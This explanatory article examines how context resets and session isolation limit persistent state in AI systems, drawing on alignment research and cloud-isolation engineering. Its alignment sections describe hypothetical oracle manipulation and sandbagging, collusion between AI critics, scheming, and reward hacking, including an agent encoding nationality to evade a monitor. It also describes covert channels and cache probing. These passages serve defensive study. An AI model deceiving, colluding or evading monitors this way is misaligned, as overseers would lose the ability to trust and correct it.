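# Session isolation and context resets as controls on persistent state in AI systems

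## Where an AI system keeps state between sessions

Session isolation and context resets are controls on an AI system's persistent state, meaning anything that arises in one session and can change behaviour in a later one. A session is one bounded use of the system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot or a single task for a coding assistant. It starts with an empty or freshly assembled context, which is the text and other input that a model can use to produce its next output. A context reset discards that input and starts again from a fixed or deliberately written text. Session isolation stops one session from reading or changing the state of another.

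How much session isolation and context resets achieve depends on where the system keeps its state. The language model itself retains nothing from one request to the next, but the software around it stores a good deal, and a reset clears only part of that.

### The stateless model

A language model computes its output from the present context and its weights, which are numbers set during training. Every session of the same model version uses the same weights. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software then draws one, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation until the reply is finished. Engineers call the model stateless because generating a reply does not change the weights, and an earlier exchange affects a later reply only if someone puts it back into the context.

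Companies that sell access to models design their interfaces around the models' lack of memory between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call Claude models from their own programs, the service is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. The developer can also write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and these work as input just as real ones do because the model has no separate record to compare them with.

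Some services store the conversation for the developer, which can look like memory in the model. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", but lets a developer pass the identifier of an earlier response instead of its text. OpenAI keeps the text on its servers and adds it to the context again with each request. It still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

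Someone also has to choose which parts of the stored history go back to the model. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to store the history, select the relevant parts for each call and prune harder when the total comes too close to the model's limit. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that added history makes replies more coherent but leaves the underlying model stateless, so an agent's apparent persistence depends on how a user curates, summarises or appends the earlier text. If the history is incomplete, earlier decisions may vanish or reverse. They therefore object to treating such agents as ordinary agents with stable goals. Their argument is sound for the model alone but weaker for a whole product, since software that reliably restores the same text gives the system a fairly stable past.

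### Five places where state survives

State can survive between sessions in the context, in caches and the running environment, in a memory store, in external state, and in the weights. A memory store is a file or database that the system keeps and reads back into later contexts. External state means the traces a session leaves outside that store, in files, shared services, published text or people.

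One small request can reach all five. Suppose a programmer uses a coding assistant on a project whose standing instructions require it to run the tests before every commit (a saved set of changes to the code). She needs an urgent fix, so she tells the assistant to skip the tests "just this once".

Her request first enters the context. The software resends it with every later turn, so it can still affect the second and third fixes of the evening, though she meant it only for the first. If the session runs long enough, the context approaches the context window, the maximum number of tokens for a single request to the model. The software may then use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary while the session continues. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed early instructions,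 according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A summary could omit her request altogether, or keep "skip the tests" and lose "just this once". Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, so the rule returns word for word, but her exception remains only in whatever form the summary gave it.

A prompt cache stores the intermediate values that a model calculates for each token in a prompt. Without a cache, the service would have to reprocess the full history on every turn, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, so providers keep these values for a while. OpenAI stores the values rather than the tokens themselves, and a later request can reuse them only where its opening matches exactly. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets the same condition. Reusing the values saves calculation without adding text to anyone's context, so the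 programmer's request does not reach a different conversation through the cache. OpenAI warns of a narrower leak, cache-hit probing, in which someone submits guessed prompts and watches for cache hits to learn whether matching content was processed earlier.

The running environment is more likely to carry state between sessions. Coding assistants often run their commands in a container, a closed-off workspace with its own files and programs. According to Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*, an active container keeps its files, running processes, shell sessions and environment variables. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* specifies that in some configurations even the variables inside a Python program persist across requests that reuse the container. If the assistant skipped the tests by setting a variable that turns them off, the next session in that container inherits the setting, and its context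 may not mention it. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, Codex runs a project's setup script, then stores the container's state for up to 12 hours and uses it for new tasks. A setup script that turned the tests off would affect every task that starts from that stored state.

Claude Code's memory store consists of instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes. Anthropic calls the note-writing feature auto memory and turns it on by default in local sessions. One category of note, "feedback", covers the user's corrections and the approaches the user confirms. The request to skip the tests could plausibly be saved there as a general preference for skipping them on small fixes, though it might not be, since the assistant does not save something in every session. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period,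 but memory files stay until the user or the assistant edits or deletes them. Each new conversation loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever comes first, and the assistant opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The notes affect the model only as part of its context, and nothing enforces them, so a later session may follow the supposed preference or ignore it.

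External state can persist between sessions without a memory feature. For example, an assistant might skip the tests by editing a configuration file, then commit the change. A new Claude Code session has access to the project's files, current branch and recent commits, so it can find the changed setting, which now looks like ordinary project practice. A colleague can also find the setting and copy it into another project. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but the snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Rewinding the session therefore doesn't recall untested code that has already gone out to customers.

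The last place is the weights, which ordinary use does not change. They change only if the developer trains on data or feedback from deployed sessions (live-use training). OpenAI does not train on data that customers send through its programming interface without their explicit consent, so by default the request would not affect the weights. If a developer does train on such sessions, and users have rewarded quick fixes, the next version might be slightly more likely to skip tests for everyone, with no stored note to delete. The same shortcut across many users could have this effect, though one conversation among millions would hardly matter.

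| Place | How long state lasts | Who can write to it | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends or compaction replaces it; a saved copy can last longer | The user, the application's developer, the model through its outputs, tools through their results | A context reset |
| Caches and running environment | Minutes to hours for caches; the life of the container for files and processes | The provider's software for caches; users, setup scripts and the model's commands for the environment | Expiry for caches; replacing the container for the environment |
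| Memory store | Until someone edits or deletes it | The user, the model, colleagues and administrators who share instruction files | Editing or deletion |
| External state | Indefinitely | Any person or program with access | Separate clean-up in each place, where that is possible |
| Weights | As long as the model version stays in use | The developer, through training | Replacement with a version that training on those sessions did not affect |

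Anthropic keeps cache entries for at least five minutes or one hour, depending on the option chosen, and offers no way to clear them manually. OpenAI guarantees 30 minutes or 12 hours on its newer models and may keep entries longer.

Saved copies of the context matter more, because loading one undoes a reset. Anthropic offers a trial feature that stores a conversation on its servers and deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to the "conversation" objects that developers can create to carry a dialogue across sessions and devices. In Claude Code, a "session" is the saved conversation itself, which a user can reopen after exiting. If a user asks it to skip the tests for an urgent fix, closes the program that evening and resumes the conversation the next morning, the request is back in the context word for word.

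### What a reset and isolation leave in place

A short update rule makes the reach of each control exact. Let *C* stand for the context, *R* for the caches and running environment, *M* for the memory store, *E* for external state and *W* for the weights. Each step of a session then has two parts:

*y* ~ P( · | *C*, *W* )

( *C*, *R*, *M*, *E*, *W* ) → ( *C′*, *R′*, *M′*, *E′*, *W* )

The first line describes the stateless model. Software draws the output *y* at random (~) from the probabilities P that the model assigns given only the context and the weights. The second line describes the stateful system. The arrow leads from the state before the step to the state after it, and a prime marks each place that the output, the actions it triggers or new outside input may have changed. *W* has no prime because use alone does not alter it.

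The two controls act on the same five letters:

Context reset: ( *C*, *R*, *M*, *E*, *W* ) → ( *C*₀, *R*, *M*, *E*, *W* )

New isolated session: ( *C*, *R*, *M*, *E*, *W* ) → ( *C*₀, *R*₀, *M*, *E*, *W* )

A reset replaces only the context, with a fresh context *C*₀. Isolation gives the new session its own fresh context *C*₀ and its own clean environment *R*₀. Neither control alone changes the memory store, external state or the weights.

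A fresh context can also contain state from earlier sessions. In a product with a memory store, *C*₀ = *s* + *L*(*M*), where *s* is the fixed starting text and *L*(*M*) is whatever the software loads from the memory store at the start. If the assistant saved a note about skipping tests, a reset removes the programmer's request from the context, but the loading step can bring back a version of it. The assistant may also read the project's files later in the session, which adds content from *E* to the context.

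Products draw these boundaries in different places. Anthropic separates cache entries by organisation and, on some platforms, by workspace within an organisation. Two sessions in one workspace can therefore share an entry, but this passes no new text between them because only identical prompts match. A new session has a separate running environment only if it gets a new container. Claude Code users can run parallel sessions in git worktrees, which are separate working directories for different branches of one project. However, Anthropic documents that all worktrees of a project share one auto memory directory, so a note from one session can turn up in another even if the programmer keeps the sessions' files apart.

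An operator can extend isolation to memory and external state by giving each session its own store and its own accounts, but must do this separately for each place where the system keeps state. Sessions that use the same model version share its weights, so the operator cannot isolate the weights in this way.

### Information, behaviour and goals

The things that persist also differ in kind. They can be information, such as the fact that Tuesday's fix went out untested, or behaviour, such as skipping tests. They can also be goals, which are outcomes that a system's actions tend to bring about even as circumstances change, such as getting code accepted quickly at the expense of checking it.

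Information, behaviour and goals can each persist without the others. A dated note about the untested fix preserves information, and may well lead a later session to run the tests first. A changed configuration file preserves the behaviour but not the information, so the tests do not run and the next session has no record of why. A goal may be written in plain text, such as a line in a task list saying that all fixes must ship by Friday, and anyone who finds the line can delete it. If training produced the goal, there is no such line, and people have to infer the goal from what the system does in many different situations.

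A repeated action is poor evidence that an AI system kept state between sessions. Perrier and Bennett distinguish continuity, which is an agent keeping its identity within a single run, from persistence, which is keeping it across separate runs. They also stress that the same query can yield different outputs because each output depends partly on chance. An assistant that skips the tests on Tuesday and again on Friday may have read a note saved from the first session. It may equally have answered two similar requests from the same weights, with no information from the first session available in the second.

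The goals a system learns in training can depend on the length of an episode, the stretch of activity over which developers count its reward. A training episode need not be the same length as a session of use. If every episode ends when a reviewer accepts the code, the system loses no reward for skipping a test when the fault it would have caught appears a week later. If one episode spans several sessions, training can reward a system for leaving files or notes that help it in the next session. A system trained this way could learn to pursue an aim across context resets, even though each session begins with a fresh context.

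## Which harms a reset can prevent and which it cannot

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, proposed resets long before coding assistants kept memory files. They worried about a system more capable than its overseers and with different aims, and reasoned that it could not build up a plan over many tasks if it started each one from the same blank state. A reset does prevent plans that depend on a record of earlier sessions, but it does not remove aims in the system's weights, which carry over to every session. Several researchers have therefore turned to changing the training that produces those aims.

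### Resetting an oracle after every answer

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses how to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of resetting the oracle after each answer. Every question then goes to the same starting version, which has no record of earlier questions or of what people did with the answers.

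An oracle can do some things over a long series of answers that it could not do in one. Suppose a finance ministry consults an oracle every week. Over several months, an oracle with memory could learn which arguments persuade a particular official, then lead her in small steps to a policy she would have rejected outright. It could also give a slightly worse answer this week to get more computing power next month. A reset removes the record the oracle would need to manipulate the official gradually. It also ends the version that gave the worse answer before that version can use the extra computing power.

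Whether the oracle would still make that sacrifice depends on what it values. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concede that resets are useless if the oracle values the continuation of similar systems. Next month's oracle is a copy of this week's and has the same aims. An oracle that wants only a good score on its present answer gains nothing from helping the copy. But if the oracle wants systems like itself to have more influence, it has as much reason to make the sacrifice as it had without the reset, and the copy can use what it finds without remembering any arrangement.

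The reset also clears only the AI's context. The official remembers last week's answer, so if every fresh copy leans towards the same policy, the answers' influence on her still accumulates.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether a very capable system needs long-term aims. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translation or engineering design, each with tasks of limited scope and duration.

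Drexler challenges the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples include self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change and acquiring resources, all of which help with almost any long-term project. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could adopt the subgoal of converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

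Drexler replies that the thesis applies to goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and greater intelligence would not widen that goal. Preparing for the distant future wastes resources in a task that ends soon, so developers who optimise the system for its task can also train such preparation away. He argues that larger projects also break down into bounded tasks, such as consulting the users, configuring a system, monitoring its quality and upgrading it.

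Drexler argues that memory can help AI systems collude, meaning that they cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. If one system proposes answers, another criticises them, and both remember earlier rounds, the critic can let a bad proposal pass in return for a later favour. Drexler therefore recommends applying fixed copies without memory to one problem after another, which makes each decision "history-blind". Resets do not address another condition on his list, similarity among the systems. Two fresh copies of one model share all their weights and may prefer the same outcome without ever having exchanged a message. To counter this, he relies on systems with different histories, information and roles, including critics any one of which could expose a misleading answer.

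The argument works best for a system like the translator, where the user's task and the training task both end with the sentence. It works less well for a coding assistant, because the user's request to fix a bug is bounded, but training may have given the assistant an open-ended aim, such as getting its code accepted wherever it can.

### The Scientist AI and its rule against memory

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. They write that an agent typically stores its goals, defining attributes and situation in an internal state, which it updates as observations arrive. This gives the agent situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it stands, and may lead to hidden aims. The Scientist AI would by design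 keep no internal memory between queries. Each query would go to a "fresh instance", and two identical queries would return the same result.

An operator could easily undo the isolation between queries. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the operator feeds the system's own outputs and new observations into the next query, the system can update its knowledge from call to call and becomes an agent. Today's chatbot software breaks this isolation in much the same way whenever it resends a conversation or loads a memory file.

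Even with the rule in force, a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a query, especially one that mentions the AI, its operator and a pending decision. Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving the AI out of the query. Where that is impossible, the questioner can stipulate that the AI has no connection to the world and ask for probabilities under that assumption.

An AI system that keeps no memory can still do harm with a single answer. A published election forecast may change how people vote, and if several different forecasts would each come true once published, the oracle in effect picks the outcome. A reset comes too late to prevent this, so Bengio and colleagues would use the same hypothetical framing here.

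Bengio and colleagues argue that the way the Scientist AI would learn should discourage hidden goals in the system itself. Its training would favour theories with short descriptions, and each extra bit would halve a theory's prior probability (its probability before it is compared with the data). Ten bits of hidden instructions would therefore make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable before that comparison. Long-term scheming would also take computation away from accurate prediction, which training rewards. They ask for more research on this point. The argument gives little reassurance about current language models, which learn by imitating human text and, they suggest, may pick up human-like agency from it.

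### Goals that return with the weights

A reset does not change the weights, so it cannot remove a tendency that training put there. If the weights make a coding assistant likely to skip tests near a deadline, a fresh session with the same deadline in its context is as likely to skip them as the last one.

Starting afresh does not reduce the risk from repeated use either. If each session independently has a probability *p* of causing some harm, the probability of at least one harmful session among *n* is

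1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each session independently has a one in 1,000 chance of going bad, the chance of at least one bad session in 1,000 is about 63 per cent. Isolation can keep one bad session from making the next one worse, but it does not lower the one in 1,000 chance for each session.

Separate sessions could advance the same plan without any memory of it. For example, training might leave a model with a tendency to weaken the access checks in any code that handles payments. Each session could then make one small change to a different company's software, and the changes would accumulate in external state. The sessions wouldn't need to communicate, because the same weights produce the same tendency in each.

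A reset erases plans that exist only in the context. An assistant that had spent three hours working out how to get past a particular monitor would lose that work. The next session may reach the same plan if it has the same aims and can find the same information, but it has to start over. If a plan takes longer than one session to complete, repeated resets could prevent the assistant from ever completing it, provided that it cannot save its progress elsewhere.

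### Episodes, sessions and how far ahead a goal reaches

A system has reason to prepare for later sessions only if it cares about what happens in them. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines how training might produce such a concern. He focuses on scheming, which he defines as performing well in training to gain power later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, and Carlsmith notes that people use "episode" in two senses.

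The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit developers find natural, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. The "incentivised episode" is the period over which training actively pressures the model to care about consequences. Nothing that happens after it ends affects how training changes the weights. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode cannot be longer than six months, though it may be much shorter. Developers can easily confuse the two. For example, they might treat the prediction of a single word as an episode, but standard language model training also rewards computation that helps predict later words.

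The operator sets the length of a deployment session, which need not match either kind of episode. If a developer trains a coding assistant on week-long projects and the operator resets it every hour, the assistant may still leave files that make work later in the week easier. An operator can also let a model run for a month when the developer has trained it only on five-minute tasks, in which case nobody has observed how it weighs one week's results against the next week's.

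A reset at the end of an episode takes away nothing of value to a system whose only goal is reward within that episode. Carlsmith notes that such a system can still cheat or deceive to get that reward, especially if the episode is long. A system whose goal extends beyond the episode has a reason to help its successors, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conceded.

Short training episodes make long-term goals less useful but do not rule them out. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn to want coins within the ten minutes or over all time, and both goals might earn the same reward. He suspects that goals have no time limit unless training gives them one. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes may still want a problem solved after the time runs out.

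Training discourages a long-term goal when pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. If a model has five minutes to solve a problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it this century, it gets no credit, and the update to its weights discourages such letters. But training can't penalise a long-term goal that leads to the same behaviour as a goal limited to the episode. A model that wants coins but is unaware of any other episode has no occasion to give up coins now for coins later. It may discover that choice only in deployment, where its weights are no longer corrected unless the developer trains it on live use.

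In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25 per cent probability of scheming in a model that is goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human level, if developers train it with standard methods on long real-world tasks. He thought shorter tasks could reduce the risk. His estimate is a judgement and isn't based on a measured rate.

### The context-swapping experiments

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether short-sighted training reliably produces short-sighted behaviour. Their experiments used very small systems and predate today's AI assistants.

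A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, perhaps by driving away readers with unusual tastes. Krueger and colleagues, who started from this example, call such a change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's behaviour changes the inputs it will receive later. The learner has an incentive to cause the shift whenever doing so would improve its score. They call the incentive hidden as long as the learner doesn't act on it, and they worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could make the learner start acting on it.

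To check for this they built a small game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the present step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards a weight of zero, so the agent was supposed to ignore the next step and defect. They counted cooperation as failure because it meant the agent was giving up present reward to improve its own future inputs.

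The agents passed when trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts an agent towards the actions that earned more reward. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents learn side by side and copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth at set intervals. The rewards and the zero weight on future rewards were unchanged, yet agents in large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. Selection among the agents could favour those that did well over several steps, even though each agent was trained on the reward from one step only.

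Some populations cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot explain their cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that it arose because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, and so tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when selection takes place.

Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in Q-learning, without any selection among agents. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, in this case from the average reward the action has earned so far. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled on cooperating most of the time. The researchers had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result; otherwise the agent always learned to defect. The runs are good evidence that a nominally short-sighted algorithm can fail in this way, but they don't reliably indicate how often it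 would.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the agents through parallel copies of the game. After each step, every agent moves to the next copy, so the next agent to arrive gets the benefit of its cooperation. An agent that invests in the future now helps a competitor, so selection stops favouring such investment. For this to work fully, there must be more copies than steps between rounds of selection, and the copies must not influence one another.

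In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With Q-learning, it left no agents that cooperated most of the time. It also worked in a prediction task where a deliberately wrong guess about one number made another number easier to predict at the next step.

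Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article increased that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers came back more often the more they liked what they saw. Under population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive.

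On the news site, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender swapped in from another copy serves readers for whom different articles are best.

Real deployments resemble the news site more than the game. Users differ, and supposedly separate sessions may act on the same people and files, which violates the condition that the copies stay independent. The agent in the game had only one adjustable number, so its failure rate is not evidence of how often large models would fail. The experiment does show that giving future reward zero weight does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour if another part of the process selects for long-term results. Developers who compare several versions of a model and release the best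 one are also selecting, although Carlsmith expects such outer rounds to exert much weaker pressure than direct updates to the weights.

### Training on short horizons with MONA

More recent work has applied short-sighted training to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone.

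In one experiment, an agent turned a request into test cases and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any code would pass. Training reinforced the easy tests at the first step because they led to more reward at the second.

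The name MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". With *r* for the reward at a step and γ for the weight on the future, the two methods train an agent to choose its action at step *t* as follows:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: maximise the expected value of *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: maximise *r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

*A*ₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing the action's results. An agent that writes trivial tests therefore gets no credit for how easily it passes them. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer at the time.

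In the coding test, the MONA agent earned less training reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. A second experiment gave the agent loan applications in which nationality helped predict the outcome, while a monitor searched the agent's notes for any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide the nationality in its notes in coded form, but MONA did not.

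The remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place in a simple grid where a camera checks the agent's work. The agent is supposed to score with one block, but it can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study that reproduces the setup, reports cheating rates of 91.5 per cent under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0 per cent under MONA.

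Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to persuade the overseer that a bad action is a good one. MONA also does not protect against single-step hacks, such as flattering a user.

The protection also depends on how the overseer forms its approval. If approval reflects what the agent's actions achieved, multi-step hacking can return. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes a spectrum, at one end of which approval follows outcomes so closely that MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If outcomes are kept out of approval, however, the agent will not discover good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues judged this limitation too serious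 for the systems of early 2025 and proposed the method for much more capable ones.

A developer could use the same principle to match the training horizon to the session. Training would count the reward within one session plus the overseer's approval, and ignore later sessions. An assistant that left a helpful file for its successor would then gain nothing unless the overseer saw the file and approved. This would weaken the incentive to influence later sessions, which a reset cannot remove. Nobody has shown that it works at this scale. The language-model experiments had two steps per episode, and an overseer would find a whole day's session much harder to judge than one step.

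Removing an incentive also does not necessarily remove a goal. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a hack because of the character it has acquired, even if its reward does not encourage the hack. Carlsmith adds a complication specific to far-sighted approval. If overseers reward the actions that seem best for a company's long-term profit, and they judge well, the highest-scoring model may be one that really pursues long-term profit. That model's goal would extend far beyond the episode, even though training never counted rewards from outside it.

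### Harms prevented, delayed and untouched

The verdicts below assume that the new session cannot read saved transcripts or memory files from the old one.

- **Manipulation that depends on remembering how one person reacted before:** prevented. A fresh session can still try the same approach on everyone.
- **A worse answer now in exchange for a later advantage:** prevented if the system cares only about its present run, untouched if it values the success of similar systems.
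- **Favours exchanged between AI systems over several rounds:** prevented if all of them start afresh each time. Copies with the same aims may still cooperate without any exchange.
- **A temporary instruction that lingers in the context:** prevented, unless the system has already acted on it elsewhere.
- **A long plan that exists only in the context:** delayed until a later session works it out again.
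- **A plan with its progress stored in shared files or services:** delayed until a later session finds the files.
- **A harmful habit or goal in the weights:** untouched.
- **Small harmful changes that many sessions make independently:** untouched.
- **Harm from a single answer or action:** untouched.

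## Separating one session from another

Sessions share machines, databases, accounts and caches, any of which can carry information from one session to another. Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program leaked none of it.

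### Lampson's confined program

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it cannot keep information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise the program could collect a customer's data and hand the data to its owner on the owner's next call. He thought most systems could enforce this rule easily.

Lampson's second rule, total isolation, forbids the program from calling any other program. The two rules together would be enough to prevent leaks, but Lampson called total isolation "quite impractical". Even opening a file requires a call to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files and shares out the machine. Calls that look harmless can also leak information. If the supervisor refuses to open files that are already in use, one program can signal another by keeping a file open.

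Some leaks use storage, such as a file that one program writes and another reads later. Others use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, whose amount can encode data. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for passing information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy calculation and reading from disk, and another program running alongside it can detect the pattern in the machine's speed.

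Lampson therefore replaced total isolation with a weaker rule, transitivity. A confined program may call programs the customer trusts, but any other program it calls must be confined too. To close the covert channels, the supervisor has to make the program's use of the machine match a pattern the customer specifies, slowing the program down if necessary. Because this can take a lot of resources, he also allowed a less demanding option, which is to accept some leakage and limit how much information the channels can carry.

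A language model is stateless in ordinary use, so it meets the memoryless rule. The product around it can't meet the rule of total isolation, because it has to fetch stored conversations, run commands and call outside services. Engineers therefore have to separate sessions at each of these layers. Suppose a software company sells a contract-review assistant to law firms, and two lawyers at different firms use it while representing opposite sides of the same merger.

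### Session keys and stored conversations

Each request carries a session key, a string that identifies the session it continues. For convenience, the software company may send every lawyer's requests to a cloud provider from one account. The provider then can't tell the lawyers apart, and only the session key determines where a request goes. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, a guide to one of Amazon's options for hosting agents, states that the service checks the key's format but not whether the key belongs to the caller. If the company mixes up two keys, or accepts a key from a user without checking it, one lawyer's request can enter the other's session.

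AWS leaves this check to its customers and advises them to derive the session key on their own server from the user's verified login. For stricter separation, customers can call the agent through a different account for each user or client firm, so that AWS's permission system limits which agents each account can reach. AWS's activity log records the account and the session key together, which helps customers spot when one account enters a session that another started.

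Developers often store all users' conversations in one database, because one database is easier to run than thousands. To keep the conversations separate, the software has to check the user's identity on every read and write. Agno, a framework for building agents, has a setting for this, which the developer has to turn on. In Agno's *JWT RBAC with per-user data isolation*, a short example program, two users each see only their own session, while an administrator can see both.

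A well-separated database doesn't help if the software in front of it gives one person's data to another, as happened at ChatGPT in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the company kept user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying its database for every request. ChatGPT's server reached Redis through a shared pool of connections. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error message, but if the leftover data was of the type the second request expected, the server accepted it as valid.

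On 20 March, a server change at OpenAI caused a surge of cancelled requests. Some users then saw titles from other people's chat histories, and may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few users had their data actually shown to someone else.

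OpenAI patched the faulty library and added checks that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. A context reset would not have prevented the leak of chat titles, because the mix-up happened in the software that fetches stored data, outside the model's context.

### A virtual machine for each session

Companies save money by running many code-executing agents on one machine, each in its own container or process. AWS warns that on its Instances option, neither containers nor processes form a security boundary between agents sharing a machine. A customer should therefore put agents on the same machine only if it would trust each of them with the others' data.

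The default option in AgentCore, Amazon's service for hosting agents, separates sessions more strictly. It gives each one a microVM, a small virtual machine that works like a separate computer although it shares physical hardware with others. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes its life cycle:

1. The first request with a new session key creates a microVM with its own processor allocation, memory and file system.
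2. Later requests with the same key go to the same microVM, so the agent can build on files and results from earlier in the session.
3. The microVM stops after 15 minutes without activity or after eight hours in total, unless the customer changes these limits. It also stops if the customer ends the session or the machine fails a health check.
4. AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory.

If the assistant saves a draft to the microVM's disk for one lawyer, the other lawyer's session can't access it, and the draft is deleted along with the microVM. This protection holds even if the model misbehaves. Malicious instructions in a contract might cause the assistant to look for other clients' files, but those files are on machines it can't reach.

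Destroying the microVM does not end the session. The session key stays valid, and the next request that uses it starts a new microVM. If the customer has set up session storage, a directory that persists after the microVM is destroyed, the new microVM can read the old files. Conversation history and learned preferences can also persist in AgentCore Memory, a separate store where each user's data must also be kept apart.

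Some of the tools that agents use also keep records. AWS's *Code interpreter session characteristics* gives a 30-day retention period for session data from the tool that runs code. AWS's *Session management* gives the same period for the browser tool, which can also save recordings of a session, including network traffic, to storage the customer chooses. Destroying the machine also doesn't undo anything the agent did elsewhere, such as sending an email, or change the weights that all sessions share.

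### Files and credentials

A shared folder means sessions don't each need a copy of the same documents, but it also lets one session read or change what another has written, and agents can use it to leave each other messages. To separate files, an operator has to attach a different folder to each session. File permissions inside a session are not a substitute. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AgentCore's persistent file systems record permissions but do not enforce them, because the agent runs as the only user of its microVM. If both lawyers' requests ended up in one session, marking a file as private would not protect it.

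Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let an agent use other systems. A company can save work by giving every session the same role, which is a set of permissions with temporary credentials attached. Any code inside an AgentCore microVM can obtain the credentials of its role. If the contract assistant's role can open every client's documents, a session for one lawyer can read the other side's documents from inside its own microVM.

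AWS advises customers to give the role only the permissions the agent requires, and to identify users by signed login tokens that AWS can verify. AWS also accepts plain-text user names but recommends them mainly for development. In an example on AWS's security blog, the login service adds an employee's department to the token when the employee logs in to a chat application. Amazon's credential service can then attach that department to the temporary credentials the agent uses, and permission rules can block the agent from reading another department's records.

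### Caches that several customers share

A prompt cache is stored on the servers that run the model, as Anthropic documents for Claude Code, so destroying a session's microVM does not clear it. Providers have strong reasons to keep these caches. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* reports that caching cuts delay by up to 80 per cent on prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, and OpenAI discounts reused input by up to 95 per cent. A Claude Code engineer quoted by Willison (2026) says that caching makes long-running agents feasible and that the team treats a low cache hit rate as a service incident.

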